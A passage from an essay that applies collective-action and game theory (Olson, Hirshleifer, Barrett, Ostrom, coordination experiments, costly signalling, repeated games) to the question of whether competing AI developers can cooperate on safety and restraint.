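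One of Olson's examples is a large corporation with bad managers. The shareholders can legally dismiss them and would all gain from doing so. But a shareholder who organised the campaign would bear the trouble and expense, while most of the higher dividends would go to the other shareholders. So the managers usually stay. Olson noticed that most attempts to remove managers come from people who want the managers' jobs, a benefit they would not have to share.

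Suppose ten AI developers can each do one unit of safety work, such as devising a test for dangerous behaviour and publishing it. Each unit costs the developer that does it 10 and gives all ten developers, including that one, a benefit of 3. If all ten contribute, each gets 30 and pays 10, for a net gain of 20. If one stops contributing while the other nine carry on, it gets 27 and pays nothing. If only one contributes, it gets 3 and pays 10. Contributing leaves a developer 7 worse off whatever the others do, so none of them contributes and each ends up with 0 instead of 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

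Now suppose that one of the ten, perhaps the company with the most valuable reputation, gains 12 from each unit instead of 3. It will do its own unit even if nobody else does anything, because it gains 12 at a cost of 10. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". His condition is that a member will act alone if its share of the group's gain exceeds the cost divided by that gain. A unit is now worth 39 to the group, so the company's share is 12/39, or 31%, while the cost is 10/39, or 26%, of the group's gain.

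The group still does badly. The other nine have no more reason to contribute than before, so the group gets one unit of safety work, worth a net 29, when ten units would be worth a net 290. The company that pays also gains less (2) than each of the others (3). Olson called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested that it helps explain why large countries bear a disproportionate share of NATO's costs.

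Blomquist and her co-authors think the great powers might form a privileged group for AI safety, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests but also protect others. They add that powers acting separately could also provoke more racing. The size of the danger also matters. If a unit of safety work noticeably reduced the chance of a disaster that would destroy the developer, it could easily be worth more than 10 to that developer alone. A developer that fears catastrophe could therefore do some safety work without any cooperation, though less than the group as a whole would want.

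Olson's other exception is the selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a member contributes. In the ten-developer example, any private reward worth more than 7 is enough. A government could offer one by giving contracts only to companies that publish their safety tests. Developers could create one by sharing reports of accidents and near misses only with companies that submit their own. According to the review by de Neufville and Baum, this kind of arrangement tends to work because a group can restrict the benefit to contributors, and sharing it among them doesn't use it up.

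Some safety work benefits the developer that does it, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety and capability are often entangled in this way. A developer therefore has a reason to do the work but not to publish it.

### How many developers there are

Olson argued that large groups do worse than small ones, partly because each member of a large group usually gets a smaller share of the benefit. Say a unit of safety work costs 10 and is worth 30 to the industry because it preserves customers' trust. If two companies share the customers equally, each gains 15 and will pay for the work. If ten companies do, each gains 3 and none will pay. The argument is weaker when newcomers don't reduce the others' benefit. If the work prevents a disaster that would kill everyone, ten developers benefit just as much after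 an eleventh arrives.

Large groups are also harder to organise, and their members hardly notice what any one member does. Olson called a group "latent" if no member's contribution makes a perceptible difference to any other member, and he thought such a group would get nothing done without coercion or selective incentives. He placed "intermediate" groups between latent and privileged ones. In an intermediate group, nobody gains enough to provide the good alone, but everybody notices when somebody stops contributing. A member of such a group may keep contributing for fear that the others will stop if it does. Olson considered the outcome in these groups indeterminate.

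The handful of frontier developers, who watch one another closely, are at worst an intermediate group. Olson's pessimism is about latent groups, and the public is much closer to being one. Millions of people would benefit from safer AI, but almost none of them can expect to change anything by campaigning for it. On his theory, a few AI companies should find it easier to organise against a regulation they dislike than the public would to organise for it.

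### Total effort, best effort and weakest effort

In the ten-developer example, every unit of work adds the same amount to the benefit. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods don't work this way. Sometimes only the largest contribution counts. Only one country has to deflect an asteroid to save the Earth, and nine failed missions add nothing to one success. In other cases the smallest contribution determines the result. If each landowner on a low island builds the stretch of sea wall on their own land, the water comes in over the lowest stretch.

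The difference changes the incentives. Suppose each of the ten developers again pays 10, but now each gets 30 if all ten contribute and nothing if anyone fails to. Each is still left with 20 if all contribute, but a developer that shirks while the others contribute now gets 0 instead of 27. Developers no longer gain by free riding, so the game has become an assurance game. Hirshleifer therefore concluded that people underprovide weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. He also thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer found the same pattern in the experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

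AI safety includes goods of all these kinds.

| AI case | What the result depends on | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, routine safety research and testing | Total effort | Each developer relies on the others' work |
| Finding and publishing a new safety method | Best single effort | Each waits for somebody else to pay for it |
| Securing the weights of similar models | Weakest effort | One developer is careless |
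| Not releasing a dangerous model | Weakest effort, with a reward for breaking ranks | One developer releases it for profit |

Routine safety research depends on total effort because many small results add up. Discovering a breakthrough method is a best-shot problem because it needs to happen only once, and it is the easier case if one company or government cares enough to fund it. Getting the method adopted may be a weakest-link problem, since it has to reach every developer whose model could cause a disaster.

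A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. If several companies have models of about the same ability, a thief needs only the least protected copy. Each company has reasons to guard its weights, since they are worth a great deal of money, but a theft may harm the company much less than it harms everybody else. The companies with the best security can't make up for the one with the worst, so they may do better to help it than to improve their own defences further.

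Holding back a dangerous model is like maintaining the sea wall in that one release is enough to undo everyone else's restraint. It differs in that a developer may profit from the release, whereas a landowner gains little by leaving a gap in the wall. If joint restraint is worth 20 to each developer, and one would gain 25 by releasing its model even after counting the harm to itself, that developer is again tempted to release. The economist Scott Barrett covers mutual restraint and weakest links in separate chapters of *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

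The number of parties matters more for these goods than for any others. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of holding back, three developers will all hold back 86% of the time, but ten will all hold back only 60% of the time.

### Experiments with a shared danger

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether groups will pay to avoid a common disaster. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), which repeated part of the experiment, describes its design. Six players began with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, each player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they all faced a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing the rest of their money, depending on the version.

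Half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%. One group in ten did so at 50%, and none did at 10%.

Some of these failures can be explained without free riding. A player who contributed a fair share of the target, €20, would keep the other €20 for certain if the group reached it. If nobody contributed, a player would keep €40 with some probability, worth €36 on average at a 10% risk of loss, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. The players therefore had no shared interest in reaching the target at the lowest risk, and at 50% the two outcomes were worth the same on average. Only the 90% version tests the argument from shared interest. Half the groups failed there, even though success would have left everyone with five times as much on average as doing nothing. The groups that failed came close to the target, so their members had contributed most of the money needed and then usually lost what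 they had left.

In later work with similar games, Milinski's team found that people cooperated less when the reward for success was delayed by weeks, and less again when it went to future generations, according to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports that letting players in a similar game communicate improved results, mainly because cooperative players kept going when the group fell behind, but didn't change how the real free riders behaved.

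In Milinski's game, everyone knew how much the group had to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when nobody knows. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg to play in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost about €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and made nonbinding pledges.

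In some groups the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In others they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number after they had contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the students knew the size of the loss, which was either €15 or anything from €10 to €20.

| What the students knew | Average contribution by the group | Groups that avoided the loss |
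|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not harm cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when students didn't know the threshold that would trigger it. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 contributed so little that they were certain to cross it, and the other four still had at least an 80% chance of doing so. Students in these 20 groups proposed higher targets than those who knew the threshold, but most then contributed less than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged.

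The reason is close to Olson's point about noticeable contributions. With a known threshold of 150 and nine others giving 15 chips each, the last player should contribute too, because 15 chips cost €6 and save that player from losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, an extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays, so no individual will buy the chip for €1, even though it is worth €2 to the group as a whole.

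Nobody knows how capable an AI model has to be before it becomes uncontrollable. Each new model may add a little to the danger, while its developer gets all the profit. If the experiment is a good guide, research that shows where the danger begins will do more for cooperation than more alarming descriptions of the disaster. But the research would have to be quite precise. At the experiment's prices, an extra chip is worth buying only if the uncertain range is less than about 16 chips wide, and in the experiment it was 100.

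This lesson depends on the size of the loss. By the same arithmetic, if the loss had been more than €95 instead of €15, a one-point reduction in risk would have been worth the contribution even with the wide range, provided the others were contributing enough to bring the total into that range. The students would then have been in an assurance game. For people who think advanced AI could kill everyone, the possible loss is very large compared with what they would give up through restraint, so an uncertain threshold need not prevent them from cooperating.

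The collapse also did not clearly recur in a similar game that Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) ran in Vienna for *One bad apple spoils the barrel*. When success depended on total effort, 60% of groups reached a known threshold, and groups facing an uncertain one had a 50% chance of reaching it on average, a difference that could easily be due to luck. The players mostly kept their pledges. Carlsson, Ek and Lange suggest that the practice rounds in the earlier experiment may have mattered, because they had already shown players how others behaved. The expensive units also cost €0.50 in Vienna and €1 in Magdeburg, so players in Vienna saved less by breaking a pledge.

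They did find a collapse when success depended on the weakest effort and the threshold was uncertain. With a known threshold, nine out of ten groups succeeded, which fits Hirshleifer's view that people free ride least on such goods. With an uncertain one, the average chance of success was 15%. Average contributions hardly changed, but 5% of the players gave nothing, and four of the ten groups had no chance because at least one member had given too little. This is worrying for AI because keeping a dangerous model from being released is closer to the weakest-link game than to the other one. Pledges helped in both games. Without them, only 30% of groups reached a known threshold.

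An uncertain threshold may still be better for cooperation than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) notes that groups in such experiments cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when the damage is gradual.

We can't infer from these success rates how likely AI developers are to cooperate. The students could not lose their own money, played only one game that counted, and had no way to punish one another. Developers can watch their rivals over years and respond, which should make cooperation easier. But students who let the others pay saved only their own contributions, while a developer that keeps going when its rivals stop may also take their customers. The students also all accepted that there was a threshold and believed the same odds, whereas AI developers disagree about both.

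### Why broad agreements can achieve little

The ten developers could try to solve the problem by all promising to contribute. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) worked out how many countries would join a treaty that no outside authority enforces. In one version of his model, any country may stay out, and those that join decide jointly whether to contribute and always keep their word.

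Three developers in such an agreement would each get 9 at a cost of 10, so they wouldn't contribute. Four would each get 12 and be left with 2. If one of the four left, the other three would stop contributing and it would drop from 2 to 0, so it stays. But a fifth developer already gets 12 from the work of the four, and would be left with only 5 if it joined. The agreement therefore stops at four members, the smallest whole number above 10/3, which is the cost of a unit divided by its benefit to each developer.

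All ten developers could sign an agreement to stop work if anyone leaves, but nobody would believe the threat, because the remaining nine would each have 17 by carrying on and nothing by stopping. They would carry on, and the one that left would have 27 instead of 20. Barrett shows that repeating the game forever doesn't solve this problem, because the countries meant to punish a defector would rather renegotiate.

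The outcome changes with the benefit of each unit, if the cost stays at 10:

| Benefit of a unit to each developer | Members of a stable agreement | Total gain if all ten contributed | Total gain from the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 500 | 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 200 | 80 |
| 1.6 | 7 | 60 | 42 |
| 1.05 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Everybody joins only in the last row, where cooperation hardly matters. When the benefits are large, a few members have enough reason to go ahead by themselves, so the rest can stay out. A long list of signatures on an AI safety declaration is therefore weak evidence of cooperation, because it may mean only that signing required little of the signatories.

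Barrett's result depends on his assumptions, including that countries are identical and that benefits rise linearly with the number of contributors. Karp and Simon (2012) analysed a more general version of this kind of model and found conditions under which large coalitions are stable even though the potential gains are large. The parties can also change the payoffs. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend restricting trade with countries that stay out, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer does. If members of an AI agreement sold advanced chips only to one another, a country could lose more by staying out than it saved. This would be a selective incentive in Olson's sense.

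### Ostrom's evidence

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recounts that Olson's claim about large groups became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Her research showed that the thesis was too bleak. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations, often without the state running them. The Swiss village of Törbel has had a rule since 1517 that no villager may send more cows to the common pasture than they can feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half the money. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for the fishing spots and then moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones.

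Many communities failed, and Ostrom looked for what the long-lasting ones had in common. They had clear limits on who could use the resource and rules that suited local conditions, and the people who had to follow the rules had a say in them. Monitors answered to the users, penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, and disputes were easy to settle. The government let the users organise themselves, and larger systems had several layers of organisation.

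AI developers partly meet a few of these conditions. The group is fairly well defined because few companies can afford to build a frontier model, though newcomers can still appear. Developers could also help write their own rules, as the fishers did. But most of the people who would suffer in a disaster are outside the group, and rules that suit the developers might not protect them.

AI development mostly lacks the conditions for enforcement. A fisher at Alanya who found someone else in his spot for the day knew at once who had broken the rule and had good reason to object, but an AI developer can't easily see what a rival is training. Small penalties for a first offence work for a villager who puts one cow too many on the pasture, because the grass grows back. They are much less suitable for a company whose first offence might be releasing a model that nobody can recall.

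The right to organise is also doubtful, because competition law may treat an agreement between rival companies to slow down as a cartel. Barrett warns that companies may be unable to negotiate openly where the law forbids them to cooperate. He also observes that Ostrom's communities had a state that could step in, and that national legislation had given the Alanya cooperative authority over its fishery. The American government could back American developers in the same way, but no one can do this for the United States and China.

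## Check whether each party can expect the others to cooperate

Cooperation can fail even if nobody wants to free ride, because in an assurance game a developer that expects its rivals to race will race too.

The two-developer model shows how confident a developer must be that the other will hold back before it is better off holding back too. When each racer has a 0.5 chance of causing a disaster, A gets 60 if both hold back, 50 if it races alone, 15 if both race and 10 if it holds back alone. Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back then gives A an average of 60p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 50p. Racing gives it 50p + 15(1 − p), or 15 + 35p. Holding back is better when 15p is more than 5, so A must think there is a chance of more than one third that B will hold back. If each developer thinks the chance is only 30%, both race and get 15, although both wanted the outcome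 where each gets 60.

The threshold depends heavily on the risk. If r is 0.6, A needs only 7% confidence that B will cooperate. At 0.45, A needs 59%, and at 0.42, A needs 81%.

Holding back is harder to justify when there are more rivals. Suppose that if even one rival races, A gets 10 by holding back and 15 by racing. A then needs to see at least a one-in-three chance that all its rivals will hold back. If their decisions are independent and A trusts each of them equally, it needs to be 33% sure of a single rival, 76% sure of each of four, and 88.5% sure of each of nine. A developer that is 80% sure of each of nine rivals should see only a 13% chance that all nine will hold back, so it races.

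This result depends on the rivals deciding independently. If a single law bound all nine, so that they all held back or all raced, one third would be enough again.

### Risk dominance

When people aren't confident that others will cooperate, they may choose a safe option over one that would be better for everyone. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) describes an experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues in which two players each chose between a safe and a risky option. The safe option paid 800 whatever the other player did. The risky one paid 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. Both players did best if both took the risk, but each had to risk a certain 800 to gain another 200, which makes sense only for a player who is more than 80% confident that the other will take the risk too. When the players could not communicate, they overwhelmingly chose the safe option.

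Game theorists call a choice risk dominant if it is better for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either option. In a two-player assurance game, cooperating is risk dominant if it requires less than 50% confidence that the other player will cooperate. In the racing model, restraint is therefore risk dominant when r is 0.5, but racing becomes risk dominant when r falls below about 0.465. If a developer has four rivals and gives each an independent 50% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is only one in sixteen, so the developer would race even when r is 0.5.

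Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight experiments with 970 participants to see whether people follow this rule. In the two set-ups where cooperating was risk dominant, most players were cooperating by the eighth round. Where players needed to be between 50% and 90% confident that others would cooperate, the share cooperating ranged from 0% to 90%. In some set-ups of the researchers' new experiment, only a minority made the risk-dominant choice. The amount of confidence required was a better guide, because people cooperated more often when they needed less of it. Risk dominance is therefore only a rough indication of what people will do, and cooperation does not change abruptly when the required confidence passes 50%.

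### The minimum-effort experiments

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) tested what happens when everyone's payoff depends on the group's least cooperative member. The details here come from *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991). Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each student got $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 got only $0.10.

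Nobody could gain by free riding, since a student who lowered their effort from 7 to 6 while the others stayed at 7 lost 10 cents. Choices in the first round were widely spread, yet after the third round the lowest effort was 1 in all seven large groups. By the tenth round, 72% of the students were choosing 1.

The students understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% chose 7 immediately and 96% were choosing it by the fifth round. But after the experimenters restored the cost, 84% fell to the lowest effort within five rounds.

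Pairs did much better if they stayed together. Twelve of the 14 fixed pairs reached the highest effort. When students met a new partner in every round, their choices drifted without a clear trend. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected results from this experiment and several similar ones, showing the lowest effort in each group in the fifth round:

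| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

Di Girolamo (2015) also found that groups of three coordinated more easily than groups of six.

The confidence thresholds explain most of this pattern. A student choosing between 7 and 1 should choose 7 only if there is at least an even chance that everyone else will. With one partner this requires 50% confidence, but with 15 others it requires about 95% confidence in each. According to Crawford, students in fixed pairs were also the only ones who seemed to choose partly to influence later rounds. This gave them another advantage, because a student who patiently stays at 7 can lead one partner to do the same, but in a group of 16 this doesn't help if anyone else stays at 1.

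The number of frontier developers falls in the range where these results go from mixed to very bad. In other ways, coordination was harder in the experiments than it is in the real situation, since the students played for small sums and could not talk. The danger from AI may also depend less on the single worst developer. In a related experiment, payoffs depended on the median effort in groups of nine, and the groups settled at whatever median they started with. This suggests that early conduct could matter a lot if the world can tolerate a few racers. However, Devetag and Ortmann point out that the median game also punished players more steeply for deviating from the group, which makes the two games harder to compare.

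### What restores cooperation

Players often coordinate better when they can talk first. In the game with the safe payoff of 800, letting both players announce their intentions eliminated the failures, but letting only one player do so did not. Devetag and Ortmann also describe an experiment by Ortmann and Andreas Blume in which simple messages about intended effort helped players of the minimum-effort game reach the best outcome quickly. Weber notes that large groups in some other experiments still had difficulty after talking.

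The game theorist Robert Aumann gave a reason to doubt such messages. In the 800-point game, a player who intends to play safe gets 800 whatever the other does, so they have nothing to gain by lying. But if the safe choice gives a higher score when the other player takes the risk, a player who intends to play safe will promise to take the risk too, in order to encourage the other to take it. This is the case in the racing model, where a developer that races gets 50 if its rival holds back and only 15 if its rival races. A developer would therefore announce restraint whether or not it meant to hold back. Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether people discount such promises.

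Weber tested whether large groups could coordinate if they grew slowly. Groups that started with all 12 members failed. In other sessions, two students played first and the rest joined at times announced in advance. When the newcomers had seen the earlier results, several groups were above the lowest effort level when they reached 12 members, and some were at the highest. Every group fell to the lowest level if newcomers had not seen those results. Slow growth worked only if everyone knew that the new members knew how the old ones had behaved.

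Letting players choose their partners can work even better. In experiments that the economist Arno Riedl reports, groups of every size tested reached the best outcome once players could choose whom to interact with. Players who made high efforts shut out those who made low efforts, who then learned to try harder. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (2017), Yang, Xu and colleagues let groups merge and players leave, and large, successful groups formed in most of their communities.

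AI developers could copy parts of this. Two companies that trust each other could agree on safety rules, then admit others who had followed their progress. But students waiting to join Weber's groups could not lower anyone's payoff, and neither could excluded players in Riedl's experiments. A developer outside an AI agreement can still cause a disaster that harms the members.

Bonuses for success also improve results. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper found that groups coordinated more often when the best outcome paid more. In the racing model, a government could add 10 to each developer's payoff if all hold back. Or it could reduce the harm to a developer that holds back while a rival races, for instance by guaranteeing it public contracts. Adding just 4 to that developer's payoff lowers the required confidence further than the bonus of 10 does:

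| Confidence needed in each rival | One rival | Four rivals | Nine rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.885 |
| 10 more if all hold back | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 4 more for holding back while a rival races | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The guarantee is so effective because a party that holds back alone ends up only 5 worse off than if it had joined the race, and the extra 4 makes up most of that difference.

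Devetag and Ortmann conclude from the many successful remedies that this kind of failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Their survey shows that the collapse of large groups is far from inevitable. It is weaker evidence about how often failure occurs outside the laboratory, which they acknowledge experiments can hardly settle. The players in these experiments also knew their own payoffs and everyone else's, unlike AI developers.

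### Common knowledge

Developers can also fail to coordinate because they are unsure what their rivals know. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed with his electronic mail game that people may fail to cooperate even when they have many of these levels of knowledge, but not all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* sets out the argument for two players, and the same argument applies to two developers.

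Suppose there is a 51% chance that r is 0.2 and a 49% chance that it is 0.45. If r is 0.2, racing is always best. If r is 0.45, each developer prefers mutual restraint but will hold back only if it is at least 59% confident that the other will too. Only A learns the value of r. If it is 0.45, A's computer sends B a warning. B's computer automatically confirms any message it receives, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost.

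If B receives nothing, the risk is almost certainly low and A is racing, so B races. If A has sent a warning and received no confirmation, either the warning or B's confirmation got lost. A lost warning is slightly more likely, because the confirmation could get lost only if the warning had arrived. A therefore sees a just under 50% chance that B has the warning, which is less than the 59% A needs to hold back. So A races even though it knows the risk is high.

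The same reasoning applies to B if it has confirmed the warning but heard nothing more. Its confirmation probably got lost, and in that case A is racing, so B races too. This step repeats however many messages get through, so both developers can know about the danger, and know that the other knows, and still race.

The result depends on the payoffs. If the high risk is 0.5 instead of 0.45, A needs only 33% confidence to hold back. A can then hold back after sending a warning, even if it gets no reply, and B can hold back after receiving the warning. One message can be enough, as long as at least half of all messages arrive. The lack of common knowledge matters most where cooperating is not risk dominant.

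The game suggests how developers should communicate, even though real executives wouldn't reason through twenty rounds of confirmations. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result still holds with more realistic timing, and for larger groups that meet in public but never all together. In *Coordination in an email game without “almost common knowledge”*, a mediator informs both players in the same way, which lets them make the riskier, more rewarding choice if messages seldom fail. A warning sent by a testing institute to every developer at once could therefore help more than a long chain of private assurances.

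### The security dilemma and costly signals

A developer may also be unsure what its rivals want. A rival may be racing because it fears falling behind, or because it wants to win even if everybody else would stop. Jervis (1978) analysed the same uncertainty between states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies.

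Misunderstanding makes the dilemma worse. A government arming only for defence may assume that its rivals know this. If a rival objects or arms in response, the government concludes that the rival is planning an attack. In a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". By this reasoning, a country that objected only out of fear would have looked guilty.

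An AI developer that doubles its computing capacity because it fears falling behind looks much like one that does so to dominate. If two developers each see the other's new data centres as a sign of ambition, each becomes less confident that the other would hold back, and both may race. Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when defensive measures look different from offensive ones. Better protection for a model's weights looks fairly clearly defensive, but a data centre doesn't, because a company can use it for safety tests or for training a stronger model.

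A party that can survive being cheated has more time to find out what the other wants. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the American lead was large enough to keep the United States safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead. Supporters expected a catastrophe if the Soviets got the bomb first. AI developers who disagree about how bad it would be to fall behind will likewise disagree about whether they can safely wait.

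Jervis also warned against always assuming that a rival is acting from fear. British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and their conciliatory policy "helped destroy Europe". A developer therefore needs a way to tell a frightened rival from an ambitious one.

A party can reassure others with a costly signal, an action that a party with bad intentions would lose too much by copying. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) showed that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives a version of the model with numerical payoffs. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other. A hostile player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting the other. Either kind gets 0 if neither cooperates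 and loses 1 if it cooperates and the other doesn't. The players meet twice, and the stakes can be lower the first time.

Suppose each player thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is benign. In a single meeting, a benign player would need that chance to be 50% before cooperating, so nobody would cooperate. Now suppose the players meet twice, the first time for half the stakes, and anyone who defects in the first meeting finds no cooperation in the second. A benign player who cooperates from the start loses 0.2 on average in the first meeting and gains 0.4 in the second, for a total of 0.2. It would get only 0.1 by defecting. A hostile player gets 0.2 by exploiting a benign one immediately. If it pretended to be benign first, it would lose 0.3 and then gain 0.4, for a total of only 0.1. So benign players cooperate in the first meeting and hostile ones don't, which lets two benign players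 recognise each other.

With 20% trust, the first step has to be worth between 40% and 67% of the main issue. If it is smaller, a hostile player would do better by cooperating now and exploiting the other player later. If it is larger, a benign player won't take the risk. A workable range exists at every level of trust, but with 10% trust it shrinks to between 20% and 25%.

When Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory, benign players identified each other best at intermediate stakes, as predicted, but they cooperated much less often than the model predicts. Even the best signals left them quite uncertain about each other. Low initial trust also remained an obstacle, whereas in the model it only calls for smaller first steps. Costly signals can reduce mistrust between developers, but they probably won't remove it.

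A developer that considers the risk low and would race whatever its rivals did counts as hostile here, even if it means no harm. Delaying a finished model for several months is a more informative signal than signing a declaration, because a company set on coming first loses more by waiting.

Jervis recommended inspections and splitting a large deal into small steps so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. Askell and colleagues propose joint safety research and outside oversight for AI companies, and these could be steps of this kind. But in Kydd's model, a party planning to cheat later would take very small steps too.

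### Statements, conditional pledges and minimum membership

Public statements can create common knowledge. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing the employee statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). After a prominent statement, a developer knows that it isn't alone in worrying, and that its rivals know they aren't either. But worried people may still race if they expect others to, and a statement of concern doesn't commit a company to anything.

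A developer that pledges to hold back only if its rival does needn't hold back alone for longer than it takes to notice the rival racing. But if two developers make this pledge to each other, they can keep it either by both holding back or by both racing, so one still has to hold back first. They can avoid this by making restraint depend on the other's promise instead of its conduct, for example "we will hold back from 1 March if you have signed the same pledge by then". Once both have signed, both must hold back from that date.

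Conditional pledges do little to resolve doubts about motives. Such a pledge requires nothing of the developer making it until others accept, so a developer that intends to race can make one to get its rivals to slow down. Hassabis's support for a pause that every competitor joined is therefore weak evidence of his motives. A pledge to hold back only if all nine rivals do is also fragile, because suspicion about one of them can release everybody.

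An agreement that takes effect only once enough parties have joined deals with the fear of holding back alone. Suppose it requires every developer to sign. At an r of 0.5, a developer that signs gets 60 if all the others sign and 15 if any refuse, because everyone then races. A developer that refuses gets 15 for certain. Signing can't leave it worse off, so the minimum confidence it needs in the others falls from one third to zero. Once the agreement is in force, a developer that breaks it gets only 50 instead of 60, so nobody gains by cheating while the others comply. If the race is an assurance game, this kind of agreement solves most of the problem.

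When r is 0.2, signing looks just as attractive, with a payoff of 60 against 38.4. But a developer that broke the agreement while the others kept it would get 80, so each would need some reason to believe the others would comply.

Setting the required number of members is also difficult. If a single developer that keeps racing can undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint, the agreement needs every developer, and each of them can block it. If seven out of ten are enough to bring it into force, it can start sooner, but the seven have to hold back while the other three may be racing. New companies can also start racing after the agreement has taken effect. The agreement could release its members whenever an outsider catches up, but they would have to keep watching for newcomers, and a false alarm could set them all racing again.

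## Check whether promises will hold when they become costly

Members of an agreement have to decide repeatedly whether to keep it. In the two-developer model with a risk of 0.2, each developer gets 60 while both hold back, 80 if it races alone and about 40 if both race. A developer that chose only once would break its promise to hold back, but developers who expect to keep dealing with each other have something to lose by cheating.

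### Repeated play and slow detection

Suppose the developers choose every month whether to keep the promise or race, and a developer that catches the other racing will race from then on. Keeping the promise yields 60 a month. Racing yields 80 in the first month and 40 in every later month, so a developer that breaks the promise gains 20 once and then loses 20 a month. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to next month's payoff relative to this month's. The later losses are worth 20δ/(1 − δ) today, which is at least 20 when δ is at least 0.5. Cooperation therefore holds if next month counts at least half as much as this one.

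If cheating takes four months to detect, the cheater collects the extra 20 four times before the losses begin. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.84. With a year's delay, δ must be at least 0.94.

Impatience lowers δ, and so does the risk that the arrangement will end for some unrelated reason, such as a change of government. A chief executive might care 95% as much about next month as about this one, but see a 20% chance each month that the arrangement will end this way. δ is then 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. That is enough if detection takes two months, when δ must be at least 0.71, but too low if it takes four.

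Cheating in an AI race might also put the cheater so far ahead that nobody can catch up with it or punish it. Suppose each month of secret racing carries some chance of this, after which the cheater keeps getting 80 a month. The table shows how much weight each side must then put on next month for cooperation to hold.

| Monthly chance that a cheater wins for good | Caught after one month | Caught after two months | Caught after four months |
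|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 16% | 0.60 | 0.84 | No weight is enough |

In the bottom-right corner, the cheater has a slightly better than even chance of winning before anyone reacts, so even a perfectly patient developer would cheat. Detecting the cheating within a month would still make cooperation possible.

The political scientist James Fearon describes the extreme case in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather leave each other alone than have a gunfight. The threat of retaliation is useless however often they expect to meet, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate.

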